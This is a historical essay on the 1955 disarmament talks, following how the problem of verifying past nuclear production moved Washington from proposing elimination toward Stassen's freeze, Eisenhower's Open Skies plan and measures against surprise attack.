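This was a large concession from a government that had spent nine years treating inspection as a detail to settle after the ban. If a state could make hydrogen bombs in secret despite inspectors, a ban without inspectors was worth even less. Clemens and Griffiths conclude that the statement effectively ended Soviet demands for a simple ban without inspection.

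They also write that Moscow had acknowledged the possibility of hidden stockpiles, and many later accounts have described the admission in the same way. But the words they quote concern "clandestine manufacture", which most naturally means production that would take place after the treaty came into force. The surrounding passage supports this reading, since it concerns stocks that a state might secretly build up in the future. In it, Moscow warned that a state could breach an agreement by using atomic plants built for peaceful purposes to accumulate explosive material, and that an aggressor could build up a stock of weapons this way for a surprise attack.

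It was the Americans who argued that nobody could reconstruct what the plants had made since the 1940s. The Soviet government did not say this, and it gave no estimate of the error. The American and Soviet points are easy to confuse because a hidden bomb is equally dangerous however its owner got it, and because some cases fit both. For example, a state that had kept a few hundred kilograms of plutonium off its books could machine it into weapons years later in an ordinary workshop, which would be clandestine manufacture from past production. The Soviet wording covers such a case implicitly.

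The difference between the two admissions affects what a treaty could do. If inspectors could detect every secret plant but could not trace old material, they could still enforce a cutoff. A cutoff would end the production of fissile material for weapons but leave existing stocks alone, so nobody would need to know how large those stocks are. If inspectors could trace all the old material but could not detect secret plants, even a cutoff would be unsafe. Taken literally, then, the Soviet admission was more damaging to partial agreements, while the American one mainly ruled out abolition.

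The two governments also gave different reasons. The American difficulty lay in measurement and records, and would have remained even if every state had given inspectors full access. Moscow's argument started from the fact that states restricted access, and the Soviet Union insisted on those restrictions more than any other state. Much of what Moscow said could not be controlled was out of reach because governments would not admit inspectors. Greater trust between states could have reduced this problem, as the Soviet declaration on cold war disputes assumed.

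Spender treated these as separate problems when the General Assembly debated the plan in December. He said that an effective control organ would have to keep a rigorous account of stockpiles and production, but that nobody had yet devised an inspection method that could discover the extent of past production. He also warned that nuclear power stations could make explosives for weapons with little or no alteration, so inspectors would have to treat practically every atomic installation as a potential military one. The first point repeats the American statement of March in stronger language, and the second is close to what Moscow had said in May.

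### Complete prohibition by the end of 1957

The Soviet Union admitted that a state could evade control and make hydrogen bombs in secret, yet it proposed that all states give up their nuclear weapons within two and a half years. Clemens and Griffiths call this an "inner contradiction". A state that took the admission seriously would have wanted to keep some weapons in case another state cheated, but the Soviet timetable would have left it with none by 1958.

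The timetable also did nothing to ease the accounting problem. If the United States had kept making weapons until the second stage began, inspectors would have had to account for the 1956 stockpile, which held 3,692 weapons according to the declassified count. With an error of 5 per cent, they could have missed about 185 weapons. They would have had about a year to do the work, under a control organ whose powers were still expanding.

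Moscow answered that trust would grow as states settled their political disputes, withdrew their troops and saw that no attack was coming. Inspectors might then eventually get the access they needed, though Moscow never specified that they would. Clemens and Griffiths think it more likely that Moscow expected unrestricted inspection to become unnecessary. The argument has some merit, because the number of hidden weapons a government will tolerate depends partly on what it thinks its rivals would do with them. Britain, for example, does not worry about French bombs. But Britain and France took much longer than two years to develop that kind of trust, and the Soviet plan allowed for no delay if it failed to appear.

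The control posts were better suited to detecting preparations for an invasion. An invading army has to move tanks, fuel and ammunition along railways and main roads, and inspectors at the junctions would have had some chance of noticing. They might also have seen bombers gathering at an aerodrome, but they could not have known what was in a bunker fifty kilometres away. Nutting doubted that the posts were adequate even for detecting an attack. He also told the General Assembly's First Committee that nobody could guarantee that a country was reducing its army by putting inspectors in railway stations. They would have to visit barracks, depots and arms factories.

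The Brazilian delegate de Freitas Valle gave perhaps the fairest account of the disagreement in the same debate. He said both sides now accepted that disarmament required effective controls and an atmosphere of trust. The Soviet Union acknowledged that neither existed but still wanted to go ahead with planning a treaty, including its force levels and dates. The Western powers preferred to pause and build confidence first. He thought the Soviet proposals of 10 May would be "invaluable" if confidence and controls were ever established.

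The charge of inconsistency also applied to the United States. For two months its delegation had supported a plan to eliminate nuclear weapons while openly doubting that anyone could verify their elimination. The American position was easier to defend, because under the Western plan states could move to the next stage only when the control organ reported that it could proceed. An honest control organ might have examined the accounts and never allowed the last stage to begin, whereas under the Soviet plan that stage would have begun in 1957 regardless.

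Moscow gave the admission little prominence in public. The New York pamphlet edition of the text, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), advertised "Strict international control and inspection" on its cover.

### First reactions and the adjournment

The Western delegates were surprised and, at first, pleased. Moch called the proposal "historic" on the day he received it, because it repeated earlier Western ideas, but added that it looked "too good to be true". On 12 May, Wadsworth of the United States said he was "gratified to find" that Moscow had largely accepted concepts the West had long been proposing. Johnson of Canada spoke of a marked advance, and Nutting called the plan encouraging and significant.

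The British government was more guarded in public. According to the Christchurch newspaper Press (1955) of 12 May, a spokesman said that the new suggestions needed close study, especially of whether international control of the whole programme would keep every state safe. He noted that some of them, such as withdrawing troops from Germany, fell outside the Subcommittee's scope.

West Germany had joined NATO only days before the Soviet proposal of 10 May. That same day, the Western powers invited the Soviet leaders to a meeting of heads of government, and Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow may have timed its proposal to influence the atmosphere of that meeting. The Western delegations moved to adjourn the Subcommittee until the leaders had met. The Soviet delegation objected, arguing that further work in London could prepare a disarmament agreement for the leaders to conclude at the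 summit. The Western majority prevailed. The proposal was the most substantial Soviet offer in nine years, but the delegates had barely started to ask what its clauses on control meant when the talks stopped on 18 May, eight days after it was made.

Nutting reported to the Commons on 13 June, listing the Western positions that Moscow had adopted and describing the change as "an important step forward". He said the Soviet proposals were "still obscure" on other questions, and that it was not clear the control organ would have enough power to guarantee that every state disarmed. When the Liberal leader Clement Davies asked whether the government still insisted on an effective control organ, Nutting replied that this was "the nub of the whole question".

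According to Hansard, nobody in that exchange mentioned Moscow's remarks about secret manufacture or the American doubts about past production. Nutting treated control as a question of what powers the inspectors should have, much as Lloyd had a year earlier. He told the House that his government would do everything in its power to bring about a "comprehensive and effectively controlled disarmament agreement", and that the Western governments were studying the Soviet plan in detail.

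## How Washington stopped proposing elimination, May to September 1955

While the delegates in London defended the Western plan, Harold Stassen was in Washington working out what might replace it. He was a former governor of Minnesota who had helped negotiate the UN Charter in 1945, and he served as Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament from March 1955 to February 1958, according to the Eisenhower Library. The National Security Council wanted him to have one adviser each from the State Department, the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, plus at least three consultants from outside the government.

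Eisenhower created the post because his departments could not agree. In September 1953 the Council had ordered a revision of the disarmament policy that President Truman had approved in 1951. The secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission were supposed to write it together, but by early 1955 each was preparing a separate paper. Kenneth Condit, an official historian of the American military command, summarises the two main papers in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* (1998). By his account, the Defense Department thought the arms race less dangerous than any agreement it could realistically get. Its officials also held that even unlimited inspection could not ensure that a country had got rid of all the nuclear weapons it had already made, though inspectors could control further production if governments let them in.

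State Department officials drew the opposite conclusion about the arms race. They expected the Soviet Union to become able to damage the United States so badly that no war could serve a rational purpose. They did not trust this to keep the peace, since a government might attack by misjudgment or because it feared being attacked. They wanted to proceed in small steps, each beginning only when the last was working. Their example of a first step was a ban on producing nuclear fuels, which would preserve the American lead.

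### Stassen's report of 26 May

Stassen reported to the Council on 26 May, eight days after the London talks adjourned. According to Condit, he assumed that nobody could find all the existing nuclear weapons, so nobody could ever verify total nuclear disarmament. He also assumed that if the arms race continued, the Soviet Union would acquire enough weapons, and the means of delivering them, to destroy the United States. On those assumptions, it made sense to stop both arsenals roughly where they stood.

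Stassen therefore proposed a "leveling off". States would disclose all their armaments and stop making and testing nuclear weapons, and an international commission with unrestricted inspection rights would monitor compliance. Based on 1955 figures, this freeze would have preserved an American lead of about twelve to one. Stassen thought the Soviet Union would gain too, because the freeze would keep nuclear weapons out of Germany, Japan and Communist China, relieve the Soviet budget, halt the growth of American bases around Soviet territory and make a ruinous war less likely.

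A freeze would also have been easier to inspect, since inspectors would mainly have watched production plants, without having to establish that every old weapon was gone. But Stassen still needed inspectors who could look anywhere for secret plants, and Moscow had just said that states would not admit them.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records the first of Stassen's main points, that American policy "should no longer propose the elimination of nuclear weapons" as part of a system of arms control. Eisenhower had already said that he was in "substantial agreement" with the report's emphasis on how little chance there was of removing the danger through an agreement to eliminate or ban the weapons. He was giving his opinion of what would work, and neither he nor the Council gave an instruction that day to drop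 the goal.

He had already told the Council in February that discussions of disarmament reminded him of Carthage, whose citizens gave up their arms in return for Roman promises and were then attacked. In May he complained that Stassen had paid too little attention to aircraft, submarines and long-range missiles. He wanted the international commission to investigate these as well as the bombs, and to have the right to put radar stations in any country.

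### Why a few smuggled bombs seemed tolerable

Stassen's plan would begin as a bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union. Vice President Richard Nixon said it would prove inadequate in the long run unless it included every Communist country. That was politically difficult because it meant bringing in Communist China, whose government the United States did not recognise.

Stassen replied that the question would not arise for five or possibly ten years. Until then, he said, the United States would keep its "great nuclear capability", so Americans need not worry much if the Soviets smuggled a few bombs to the Chinese.

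He was talking about bombs passed to an ally, but the same reasoning applies to bombs a state hides at home. Hidden bombs matter far less to a rival that has kept its own. Stassen had found a way to raise the number of hidden weapons his government could tolerate, so that it could live with the accounting error without more accurate measurements.

Oppenheimer's panel had done the same in 1952, but the hydrogen bomb later undermined its reasoning. Stassen's argument was less vulnerable to such a change, because he relied on the American ability to retaliate and assumed nothing about how much damage the hidden bombs could do. But the United States could retaliate effectively only if enough of its bombers survived the first strike, so he emphasized warning of a surprise attack.

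Stassen described the freeze as a first phase, but nothing in his argument would have made a second phase easier. If inspectors could not account for the material already produced in 1955, they would probably do no better in 1965 without new methods, and the United States would have the same reason to keep its weapons.

Stassen hoped the government's "top two hundred policy-makers" would agree on a new policy in time for the coming summit. Eisenhower worried that such a large group would leak. He said that if the Russians learned what the Americans were assuming, they would treat it as a minimum and press for further concessions. The Council referred the report to the departments and asked Stassen to return on 1 July with an account of who agreed and who did not.

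### The departments reply

Stassen and his staff met with the Central Intelligence Agency and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles on 3 June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 6 June and the Atomic Energy Commission on 15 June. Strauss, the commission's chairman, had shared Stassen's first assumption since at least January.

That month Eisenhower approved the findings of an interagency group that had reviewed a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests, according to a US government chronology in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The group thought the United States should accept a moratorium only as part of a comprehensive agreement with safeguards. Stassen's freeze would have ended tests and production together, under inspection.

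The Joint Chiefs objected to the plan in their reply of 16 June. They said Stassen had overrated it as a protection against surprise attack and had ignored the danger of smaller wars. They feared that world opinion would make it hard for the United States to renounce the agreement even after a serious Soviet violation. They doubted that the Soviet Union would accept permanent inferiority, a fair objection, since the plan would have fixed the American lead at twelve to one. They also pointed out that the plan left out China, and that Germany and Japan would not have built up their planned forces by 1957.

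The Chiefs preferred, at least in principle, a comprehensive programme carried out after or alongside the settlement of other vital international problems. This resembled the Western plan that the American delegation had just been defending in London, except that the Chiefs, in the wording Condit gives, wrote of controlling atomic energy and of limiting, reducing and regulating armaments, and did not mention eliminating nuclear weapons. Tying even this programme to a settlement of the cold war's main disputes put it a long way off.

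Stassen sent the Council a revised version on 23 June. It would limit conventional weapons to replacements for existing ones and freeze foreign bases, troops stationed abroad and military budgets. He added force levels for Germany and Japan and a right to take countermeasures if another party cheated. He wrote that the departments generally preferred his policy to the existing one.

This was optimistic. The Defense Department still preferred the arms race to any agreement it thought likely, and wanted China included if the government went ahead anyway. The State Department wanted the first phase to include some actual reductions, nuclear as well as conventional, and the United States to hold out some hope of eventually eliminating nuclear weapons. Officials in both departments thought the plan needed something more to attract Moscow.

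State was therefore the only department that objected to dropping elimination, and it defended it only as something to hope for. In Condit's account, nobody argued that inspectors could confirm that the weapons were gone. The departments disagreed about whether to keep talking about elimination and whether any agreement was worth having.

On 27 June the Joint Chiefs wrote again to say that Stassen had misrepresented them. He had adopted several of their suggestions, such as the provisions on Germany and Japan, but they still saw "inherent risks" in negotiating arms control while other major disputes were unresolved, and with a government they thought was acting in bad faith. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, endorsed their view in a memorandum to Eisenhower the next day.

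### The Council meeting of 30 June

Eisenhower and Dulles both disagreed with the military when the Council met on 30 June. The president said he did not want to minimise the difficulties, but he thought a freeze could serve as a basis for negotiation. He also thought that negotiating would show whether Moscow had changed its position on inspection.

Dulles was more concerned about the allies. He said the United States risked losing them, along with its ability to keep bases overseas, unless it made some new progress. He thought the government should work on disarmament and the political disputes at the same time. He also believed that serious internal difficulties made the Soviet leaders want some reduction in arms, and that Stassen's proposal would respond to this while effectively freezing American atomic superiority.

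Wilson answered that he had meant only that there had to be real progress first, not that every dispute had to be settled. He was unimpressed by the United Nations inspection in Korea. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, added that effective inspection would require vast policing and spying systems on both sides.

Eisenhower did not decide. He told Stassen to work out an acceptable inspection system with the departments and to add an international pool of atomic material for peaceful uses. This left the United States with an old policy that most of the officials concerned thought impossible to check and a new one that the president had not approved. Three weeks later, at the Geneva summit, Eisenhower proposed aerial inspection under his Open Skies plan, which gave the American delegates something to discuss when the Subcommittee met again.

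### "Reserved and inactive"

The next session was to open in New York on 29 August. The United States was still a sponsor of the Western plan of March, which ended with the elimination of nuclear weapons, and Moscow had accepted much of it on 10 May. If the Soviet delegation accepted more, the Americans could come under pressure to sign an agreement they no longer believed in.

In a letter of 5 August, Stassen proposed, among other things, giving earlier American positions an "inactive status". He was by now also deputy American representative on the Disarmament Commission. According to the State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy*, he took the letter to Dulles in person and sent an identical one to Lodge.

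Lodge found this satisfactory, with some doubts. In his 1955 reply, *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, he admitted he was not certain he knew all the previous American positions. He also could not tell how inactive status would affect the former positions of Britain, France and Canada, and he warned that seeking agreement from all three before 29 August could cause serious delay.

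The point about allies was a good one, because the four governments had proposed a joint plan whose parts depended on one another. Britain and France had offered to cut their armies on the assumption that the American and Soviet armies would also shrink, and nearly all the Western nuclear weapons the plan would abolish were American. If the United States suspended its share, its partners would be sponsoring an offer they could not carry out alone.

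Lodge's own reason for wanting the old positions out of the way was that he wanted the Subcommittee to concentrate on the president's aerial plan before the British and French could "wriggle away" or the Russians could change the subject. He complained that the two allies had been too ready to take Soviet schemes at face value.

On 25 August Stassen told Sergei Striganov, the Soviet chargé d'affaires, that the United States would regard the positions it had taken in the United Nations and the Subcommittee as "reserved and inactive". According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955* (1955), he said this meant that "we would not withdraw and not reaffirm" them, though many required new study.

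His reasons were that the government had to learn more about what inspection could do and that the technology was changing. The memorandum does not mention past production, although his own report had started from that difficulty. It also records no questions from the Soviet diplomats about the suspended positions. They were much more interested in his idea for panels of experts who would visit selected sites in each country to test methods of inspection, and they asked about it two or three times.

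Time's *The First Testing* describes the Subcommittee meeting four days later in a small, low-ceilinged basement room at UN headquarters. Lodge and Stassen represented the United States, Nutting Britain, Moch France, Martin Canada and Arkady Sobolev the Soviet Union. In *Statement by the President Concerning New York Meeting*, Eisenhower (1955) hoped the delegates would show the same "frankness and cooperation" as the leaders had at Geneva.

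On 6 September Stassen formally told the Subcommittee that the United States was placing a reservation on the substantive positions it had taken before the Geneva summit, until it had studied inspection and control further. As he had told Striganov, this neither withdrew nor reaffirmed those positions, so a delegate who quoted the March plan to the Americans would learn only that they were studying the matter. Withdrawing the positions would have meant announcing that the United States no longer wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and reaffirming them would have committed it to a programme whose last stage Stassen thought nobody could verify.

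The reservation covered the ceilings on armed forces as well as nuclear weapons. Missing plutonium records are a reason to doubt a nuclear ban, but they don't affect whether the United States could accept an army of 1.5 million men. Stassen's public reason could apply to both, because soldiers are also difficult to count. But the Western governments had been offering those ceilings for months, and nothing Stassen told Striganov explains why inspecting an army had become harder since March.

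### How the other governments took it

Moscow had accepted the Western ceilings on 10 May, and less than four months later the United States would not say whether it still stood by them. Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower on 19 September that the aerial plan did not deal with the essential question of how to stop the arms race, but that adopting the Soviet proposals of 10 May would do so. Eisenhower replied on 11 October that his government was still doing the studies it needed to answer fully.

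That autumn, Soviet delegates also argued that the Americans were interested in inspection but not in disarmament. The complaint continued the next year. In the Disarmament Commission's records for 1956 (United Nations, 1956), a Western delegate answers Gromyko on "Western retreats from former positions" by denying that there had been any. He said that the current Anglo-French plan did begin with conventional forces, but that nobody was suggesting leaving out nuclear disarmament, and that the Soviet delegation was the one that had retreated, on two issues. This was a reasonable defence of Britain and France, but a weaker one of the United States, which had stopped saying whether it wanted nuclear weapons eliminated.

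Britain and France kept proposing comprehensive programmes and wanted the General Assembly to endorse actual disarmament along with aerial inspection. Lodge got Eisenhower's permission to include a limited measure of disarmament in the four Western governments' draft resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 16 December by 56 votes to 7. He thought the addition had won enthusiastic British and French support and answered the Soviet charge about inspection. He also believed it had impressed Vasily Kuznetsov of the Soviet delegation, because it brought the United States nearer to what Moscow had asked for in May.

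The experience turned Lodge against the reservation. In *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, written soon after the vote, he urged Stassen to get authority to lift it, particularly for cuts in conventional arms, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, reductions in their number and the staging of a disarmament plan. He understood why the government had made the reservation, but thought it could get the same results without something "so clumsy from a parliamentary viewpoint" that did the United States so much damage in the cold war.

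Lodge wanted the government to decide on a position, though he was not asking it to return to elimination. Other delegations would increasingly press him to say whether the United States favoured prohibiting nuclear weapons "even as an ultimate objective". In the latest volume of Stassen's study, he could find neither an answer to that question nor a clear policy on reducing the stockpiles.

Stassen's private views were clearer. In *Memorandum of a Conversation*, Secretary of State Dulles (1955) recorded Stassen telling him over dinner on 30 December that his group no longer thought substantial disarmament of any kind was in the American interest. On 26 January 1956 Stassen gave the National Security Council a list of things the United States would not agree to under his policy. The first item was "no elimination of existing nuclear weapons", according to the State Department's *Memorandum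 of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). The list also ruled out any provision for stopping nuclear tests, although his May 1955 report had allowed for one.

Dulles objected that the world would not regard such a programme as an honest attempt to reduce armaments, because it left out what most people considered the heart of the problem. He agreed with Stassen that nobody could verify how many nuclear weapons the Soviets might have hidden, but asked whether inspectors could control the long-range bombers and missiles that would carry them. He suggested that perhaps a thousand people inside the Soviet Union would be enough to prevent a surprise attack, while Stassen wanted thirty to forty thousand.

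## Open Skies and the turn to preventing surprise attack

In January 1956, Dulles asked whether inspectors could control bombers even if they could not find the bombs. He was returning to an idea that Eisenhower had taken to Geneva six months earlier. Even if nobody could establish how many nuclear weapons a country had, inspectors might still be able to tell whether it was preparing to use them.

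### Why an attack is easier to see than a stockpile

The plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb would fit in a lunch box, and a government can keep that much in a bunker for decades. In 1955, however, aircraft were the only practical way to deliver large numbers of bombs to another continent. The standard American jet bomber, the B-47, had a 35-metre wingspan and needed a runway two or three kilometres long, as well as fuel, crews and mechanics. A government planning a nuclear attack had to arm and fuel hundreds of such aircraft, move some of them to forward bases and launch them all at nearly the same time. If it also intended to invade, it had to move armies by rail and road.

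A surprise attack needed hundreds of bombs because the other side could retaliate. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Dulles saying on 28 July 1955 that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain that a retaliatory blow would not destroy it. An attacker therefore had to destroy nearly all of its rival's bombers on the ground in the first few hours, and twenty hidden bombs would not do that.

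A large force also gives inspectors more chances to notice preparations for an attack. Twenty bombs can sit in one bunker, but 200 bombers might need ten airfields. Suppose inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of noticing unusual activity at any one airfield. If those chances are independent, the probability that they miss it at all ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. That assumption is optimistic, because a week of cloud over western Russia would spoil the photographs of every airfield there.

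Miscounting the plutonium produced in 1948 leaves a permanent error in the estimate of the stockpile, but inspectors watching for an attack need to know only what the forces are doing now. If they miss an airfield on Monday, they can photograph it on Thursday. Another ten years of plutonium production would hardly make their job harder.

However, warning of an attack leaves both arsenals in place. Inspectors can also misread what they see, because a large exercise looks much like the first days of an attack. A false alarm might lead one side to ready its bombers, which would then alarm the other.

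American commentators quickly connected the new approach with the accounting problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sparring on Arms* (1955), a newsletter published that September, summarised the explanations in the press. According to these reports, officials believed that stockpiles had grown too large to inspect, that war had become unthinkable unless one side saw an opening for a decisive surprise attack, and that there was too little trust for a worldwide system of arms limits. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the air force, had reportedly told foreign air attachés that the United States would base its security on keeping atomic bombs, with mutual surveillance to prevent surprise attack.

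### The proposal of 21 July

The idea came from a panel that met in June at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia, and recommended free overflights and mutual inspection of military installations. Nelson Rockefeller, a presidential assistant, discussed it in Paris with Stassen, Admiral Radford and others, and they recommended it to Eisenhower by telegram on 19 July, two days before he spoke. They agreed to keep it from the British, the French and most of the American delegation. In *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, Dulles (1955) asked that nobody in Washington hint that the move was "premeditated and prearranged". The State Department had meanwhile discussed it with seven leading members of Congress.

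Bulganin chaired the session on the afternoon of 21 July and spoke first. He complained that the Western governments had still not given their views on the Soviet plan of 10 May. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, he then offered a shorter version that the heads of government could endorse immediately. It kept the Western ceilings for the five powers and suggested limits of 150,000 to 200,000 men for other countries. Until a full ban took effect, states would promise not to use nuclear weapons except against aggression and with the Security Council's approval. The four powers at Geneva could also promise immediately not to use them first. Bulganin again proposed control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields.

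Eisenhower began with the accounting problem. He said in the published text, *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (Eisenhower, 1955), that his government had found no inspection method "which would make certain of the elimination of nuclear weapons", and that it knew of no other government that had. He thought many past disarmament proposals were too sweeping for inspectors to enforce. He then proposed to the Soviet delegates that the two countries give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments, "from one end of our countries to the other", and let each other photograph their territory from the air. Each could take as many pictures as it liked and carry them home to study.

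At 4:42 the lights went out. Eisenhower said he hadn't known he would do that, and the delegates laughed.

The British and French leaders welcomed the speech and added ideas of their own. Edgar Faure, the French prime minister, wanted states to publish their force levels and military budgets, and inspectors to check the figures. Eden, by now the British prime minister, proposed joint inspection of the forces on either side of the line dividing Europe.

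### How the exchange would have worked

On 30 August the United States gave the Subcommittee an outline plan with the working details. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, each blueprint would identify the major land, sea and air forces, including paramilitary ones, and give their strength, command structure, location and equipment. It would also list every military plant and installation with its location. The exchange would proceed in steps, starting with the least sensitive items that helped guard against surprise attack.

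Each country would then check the other's blueprint from the air and with observers on the ground and at sea. It would use its own aircraft and cameras but carry personnel from the inspected country on every flight. The inspected country would provide airfields and communications equipment so that inspectors could report home quickly.

The blueprint and the photographs were useful mainly in combination. A photograph of an airfield means little by itself, but if the airfield is missing from the blueprint, inspectors can ask the host country to explain the omission. If the blueprint lists sixty bombers at a base and the photographs show none, inspectors know to look for the bombers elsewhere. The same method could check an army's declared barracks or a navy's ports, but not a declared number of atomic bombs. Eisenhower and Stassen also agreed privately that the exchange would not include weapon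 designs.

William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, imagined hundreds of Soviet aircraft arriving over the United States on peaceful reconnaissance and dropping nuclear bombs all at once. Dulles answered that the number of aircraft might be quite small and that the danger was remote with American personnel aboard each one.

### What cameras and control posts would each have missed

Eisenhower told Khrushchev at Geneva that the Soviet posts were impractical because they would need so many inspectors. Khrushchev replied that they were meant to reveal any forward movement of national forces. Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land war and the movement of large armies. This concern was natural, since about three million German soldiers had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The American plan was better suited to a country that bombers had surprised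 at Pearl Harbor.

The two systems had different blind spots:

| What a state might be doing | Aerial photography with blueprints | Ground control posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering bombers at a known airfield | Visible by day in clear weather, once analysts had developed and read the film | Visible at once, if the airfield had a post |
| Using an undeclared airfield | Likely to be found, because runways are hard to hide | Missed |
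| Moving an army by rail | Partly visible, with gaps at night and under cloud | Visible at the junctions with posts, in any weather |
| Moving troops along minor roads | Partly visible | Missed |
| Running an underground factory | Perhaps suspected from roads and digging | Missed |
| Keeping bombs in a hidden store | Missed | Missed |

Ground posts and aerial inspection would have covered many of each other's gaps. Ground observers could work at night, and aircraft could search the country between the posts. A jet bomber took eight to ten hours to fly between the Soviet and American heartlands, so an observer who saw a mass take-off and had a working telephone could have given useful warning. Aerial photographs were more likely to show preparations in the days before take-off.

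Krishna Menon of India made a different objection to the plans. In the United Nations' *559th Plenary Meeting* (1955), he argued that if the difficulty of finding hidden bombs ruled out abolition, similar difficulties applied to everything else. A camera could not see underground, he said, and it was "easy, quite easy" to avoid inspection posts. Since every method of inspection left loopholes, he asked why anyone should reject only the one that led to disarmament.

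Menon was right about the loopholes, but they matter more under a ban than under a system for preventing surprise attack. A state can violate a ban by leaving a bomb where it is, whereas an attacker has to bring hundreds of bombers into the open. Menon's objection is stronger against the claim, made by some experts in the American press, that modern stereoscopic cameras and trained analysts would let nothing of military importance stay hidden for long. Bomb stores were militarily important, and Eisenhower had conceded in his own speech that no known method could find them all.

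The advantage of watching for an attack was also temporary. On 28 July, after Eisenhower and Dulles reported on Geneva, the Council turned next to the American programme for an intercontinental ballistic missile. Such a missile would be launched from its own base, with little preparation that aerial cameras could photograph, and would arrive in about half an hour. Both governments were working on weapons that would make the 1955 inspection schemes much less useful for warning of an attack.

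### Moscow's objections

Bulganin told the conference that the Soviet government would study Eisenhower's proposal. At the buffet afterwards, Khrushchev told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin. He called the plan impractical and mainly propaganda, and asked the Americans to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May. Eisenhower said he would take the Soviet plan if the Soviets would take his. By Eisenhower's account, Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out". Khrushchev also objected that the proposal had nothing to do with reducing arms. Eisenhower answered that it would ease tension first and that reductions would then become easier.

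*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, dates the definitive Soviet rejection to 4 August. That day Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet that both countries were so large that a government could hide whatever it wanted from aerial cameras. "Definitive" seems too strong, though, because his letter of 19 September was more accommodating. He wrote that his government had no objection "in principle" to the proposal, but he called control and gradual disarmament an "indissoluble unity". In his view, exchanging photographs and military information would matter only once states had agreed to reduce their armaments and move towards a nuclear ban.

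Bulganin also pointed out that the plan covered only American and Soviet territory. The United States had bases in many other countries, from which its bombers could reach the Soviet Union, and both powers had allies with forces of their own. Stassen first replied that the agreement should cover each of the two countries from end to end, which did not address whether allied governments would let foreign aircraft photograph these bases and forces. On 7 October the United States offered to extend aerial inspection to other countries, including those with American bases, but the Soviet Union did not accept.

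Four days later, Eisenhower made a further concession, putting in writing what he had already told Khrushchev in the buffet. He had suffered a heart attack in September, and in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (Eisenhower, 1955) he explained that he could not answer every question until his doctors let him do more. But he remembered the Soviet proposal for inspection teams at key points, and if Bulganin thought it would help, "we could accept that too".

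Despite the offer, the main difficulty remained that the United States would learn much more from the exchange than the Soviet Union would. Anyone could already find the location and size of most important American military and industrial sites, while the Soviet Union had apparently concealed the construction of its intercontinental bombers until recently. A *Washington Post* correspondent compared the American proposal to asking for a perfect map of bomber targets in the Soviet Union.

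For Moscow this was a serious military objection. The United States had about twelve times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but its bombers could not destroy airfields they could not find, so secrecy gave the smaller Soviet force some protection. The Americans could have used the same photographs to reassure themselves that no attack was coming and to choose targets for their own. McDonnell recommends inspection intrusive enough to detect cheating but that does not become intelligence collection that gives one side an advantage. It is hard to see how anybody could have separated the two under Open Skies.

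The American military would have found the plan uncomfortable too. The *Christian Science Monitor* doubted that Washington would let Soviet air force officers observe the work of General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American strategic bombers. But the Soviet leaders could see that the Americans stood to learn much more than they gave away.

### The foreign ministers in November

The four foreign ministers took up disarmament at Geneva on 10 November. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*, Vyacheslav Molotov repeated the complaint about American bases and allies, although the Americans had offered a month earlier to include other countries. He said aerial photography would be enormously expensive, could not prevent surprise attack without ground posts and might help a foreign state prepare such an attack. He did not mention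 Eisenhower's offer to accept ground posts as well. He said the Soviet Union would look favourably on aerial photography as one form of control in the "concluding stage" of an agreement to reduce armaments and ban nuclear weapons.

By then, if the agreement had worked, far fewer bombers would have been left to photograph. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. For the Americans, the warning system would come when it was needed least. For the Soviet government, this was the safest time to reveal its military sites, because most of the American bombers that could attack them would be gone.

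Harold Macmillan, the British foreign secretary, then used the Soviet admission of May to argue against the Soviet plan. If a state could evade nuclear control, he said, it was misleading to call for total abolition. A small error in counting conventional weapons might not matter much, but with nuclear weapons it could be decisive. He proposed a more limited agreement, with some reductions, mainly in conventional forces, and inspection trials that might combine the American and Soviet schemes. Seventeen months earlier, Selwyn Lloyd had defended comprehensive disarmament to the Commons as a point of principle, but his government now argued against attempting it for the time being.

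Antoine Pinay of France stressed mistrust and reached much the same conclusion. He said the four governments could not set up a general disarmament plan, so they should agree on preliminary measures and join them into a larger scheme later. He suggested the combined inspection plans, Faure's budget checks, Eden's trial zone and a study of the technical difficulties of nuclear control. Dulles said that combining the inspection plans would be unprecedented and could signal the end of the arms race, though he admitted it was no cure-all.

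### The General Assembly vote

The Western governments brought the same approach to the General Assembly in December. Their text, in the United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (1955), asked states to keep seeking a comprehensive plan but to give priority to Eisenhower's and Bulganin's inspection schemes and to whatever disarmament was already "feasible" with adequate safeguards. On the accounting problem, it noted that "special technical difficulties" had arisen in detecting and controlling nuclear weapons material, and it asked states to keep looking for scientific methods that might overcome them.

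India wanted the Assembly to reaffirm the whole of its 1954 resolution, including the prohibition of nuclear weapons. Lodge refused in the United Nations' *First Committee, 810th Meeting* (1955). He said that no known scientific method could account for all the material, so a treaty could provide for elimination only when inspectors could effectively control it. The sponsors did quote the 1954 goals in the preamble, which let the Assembly keep the aim without treating it as feasible. They also said they had accepted five Soviet and seven Indian suggestions in whole or in substance.

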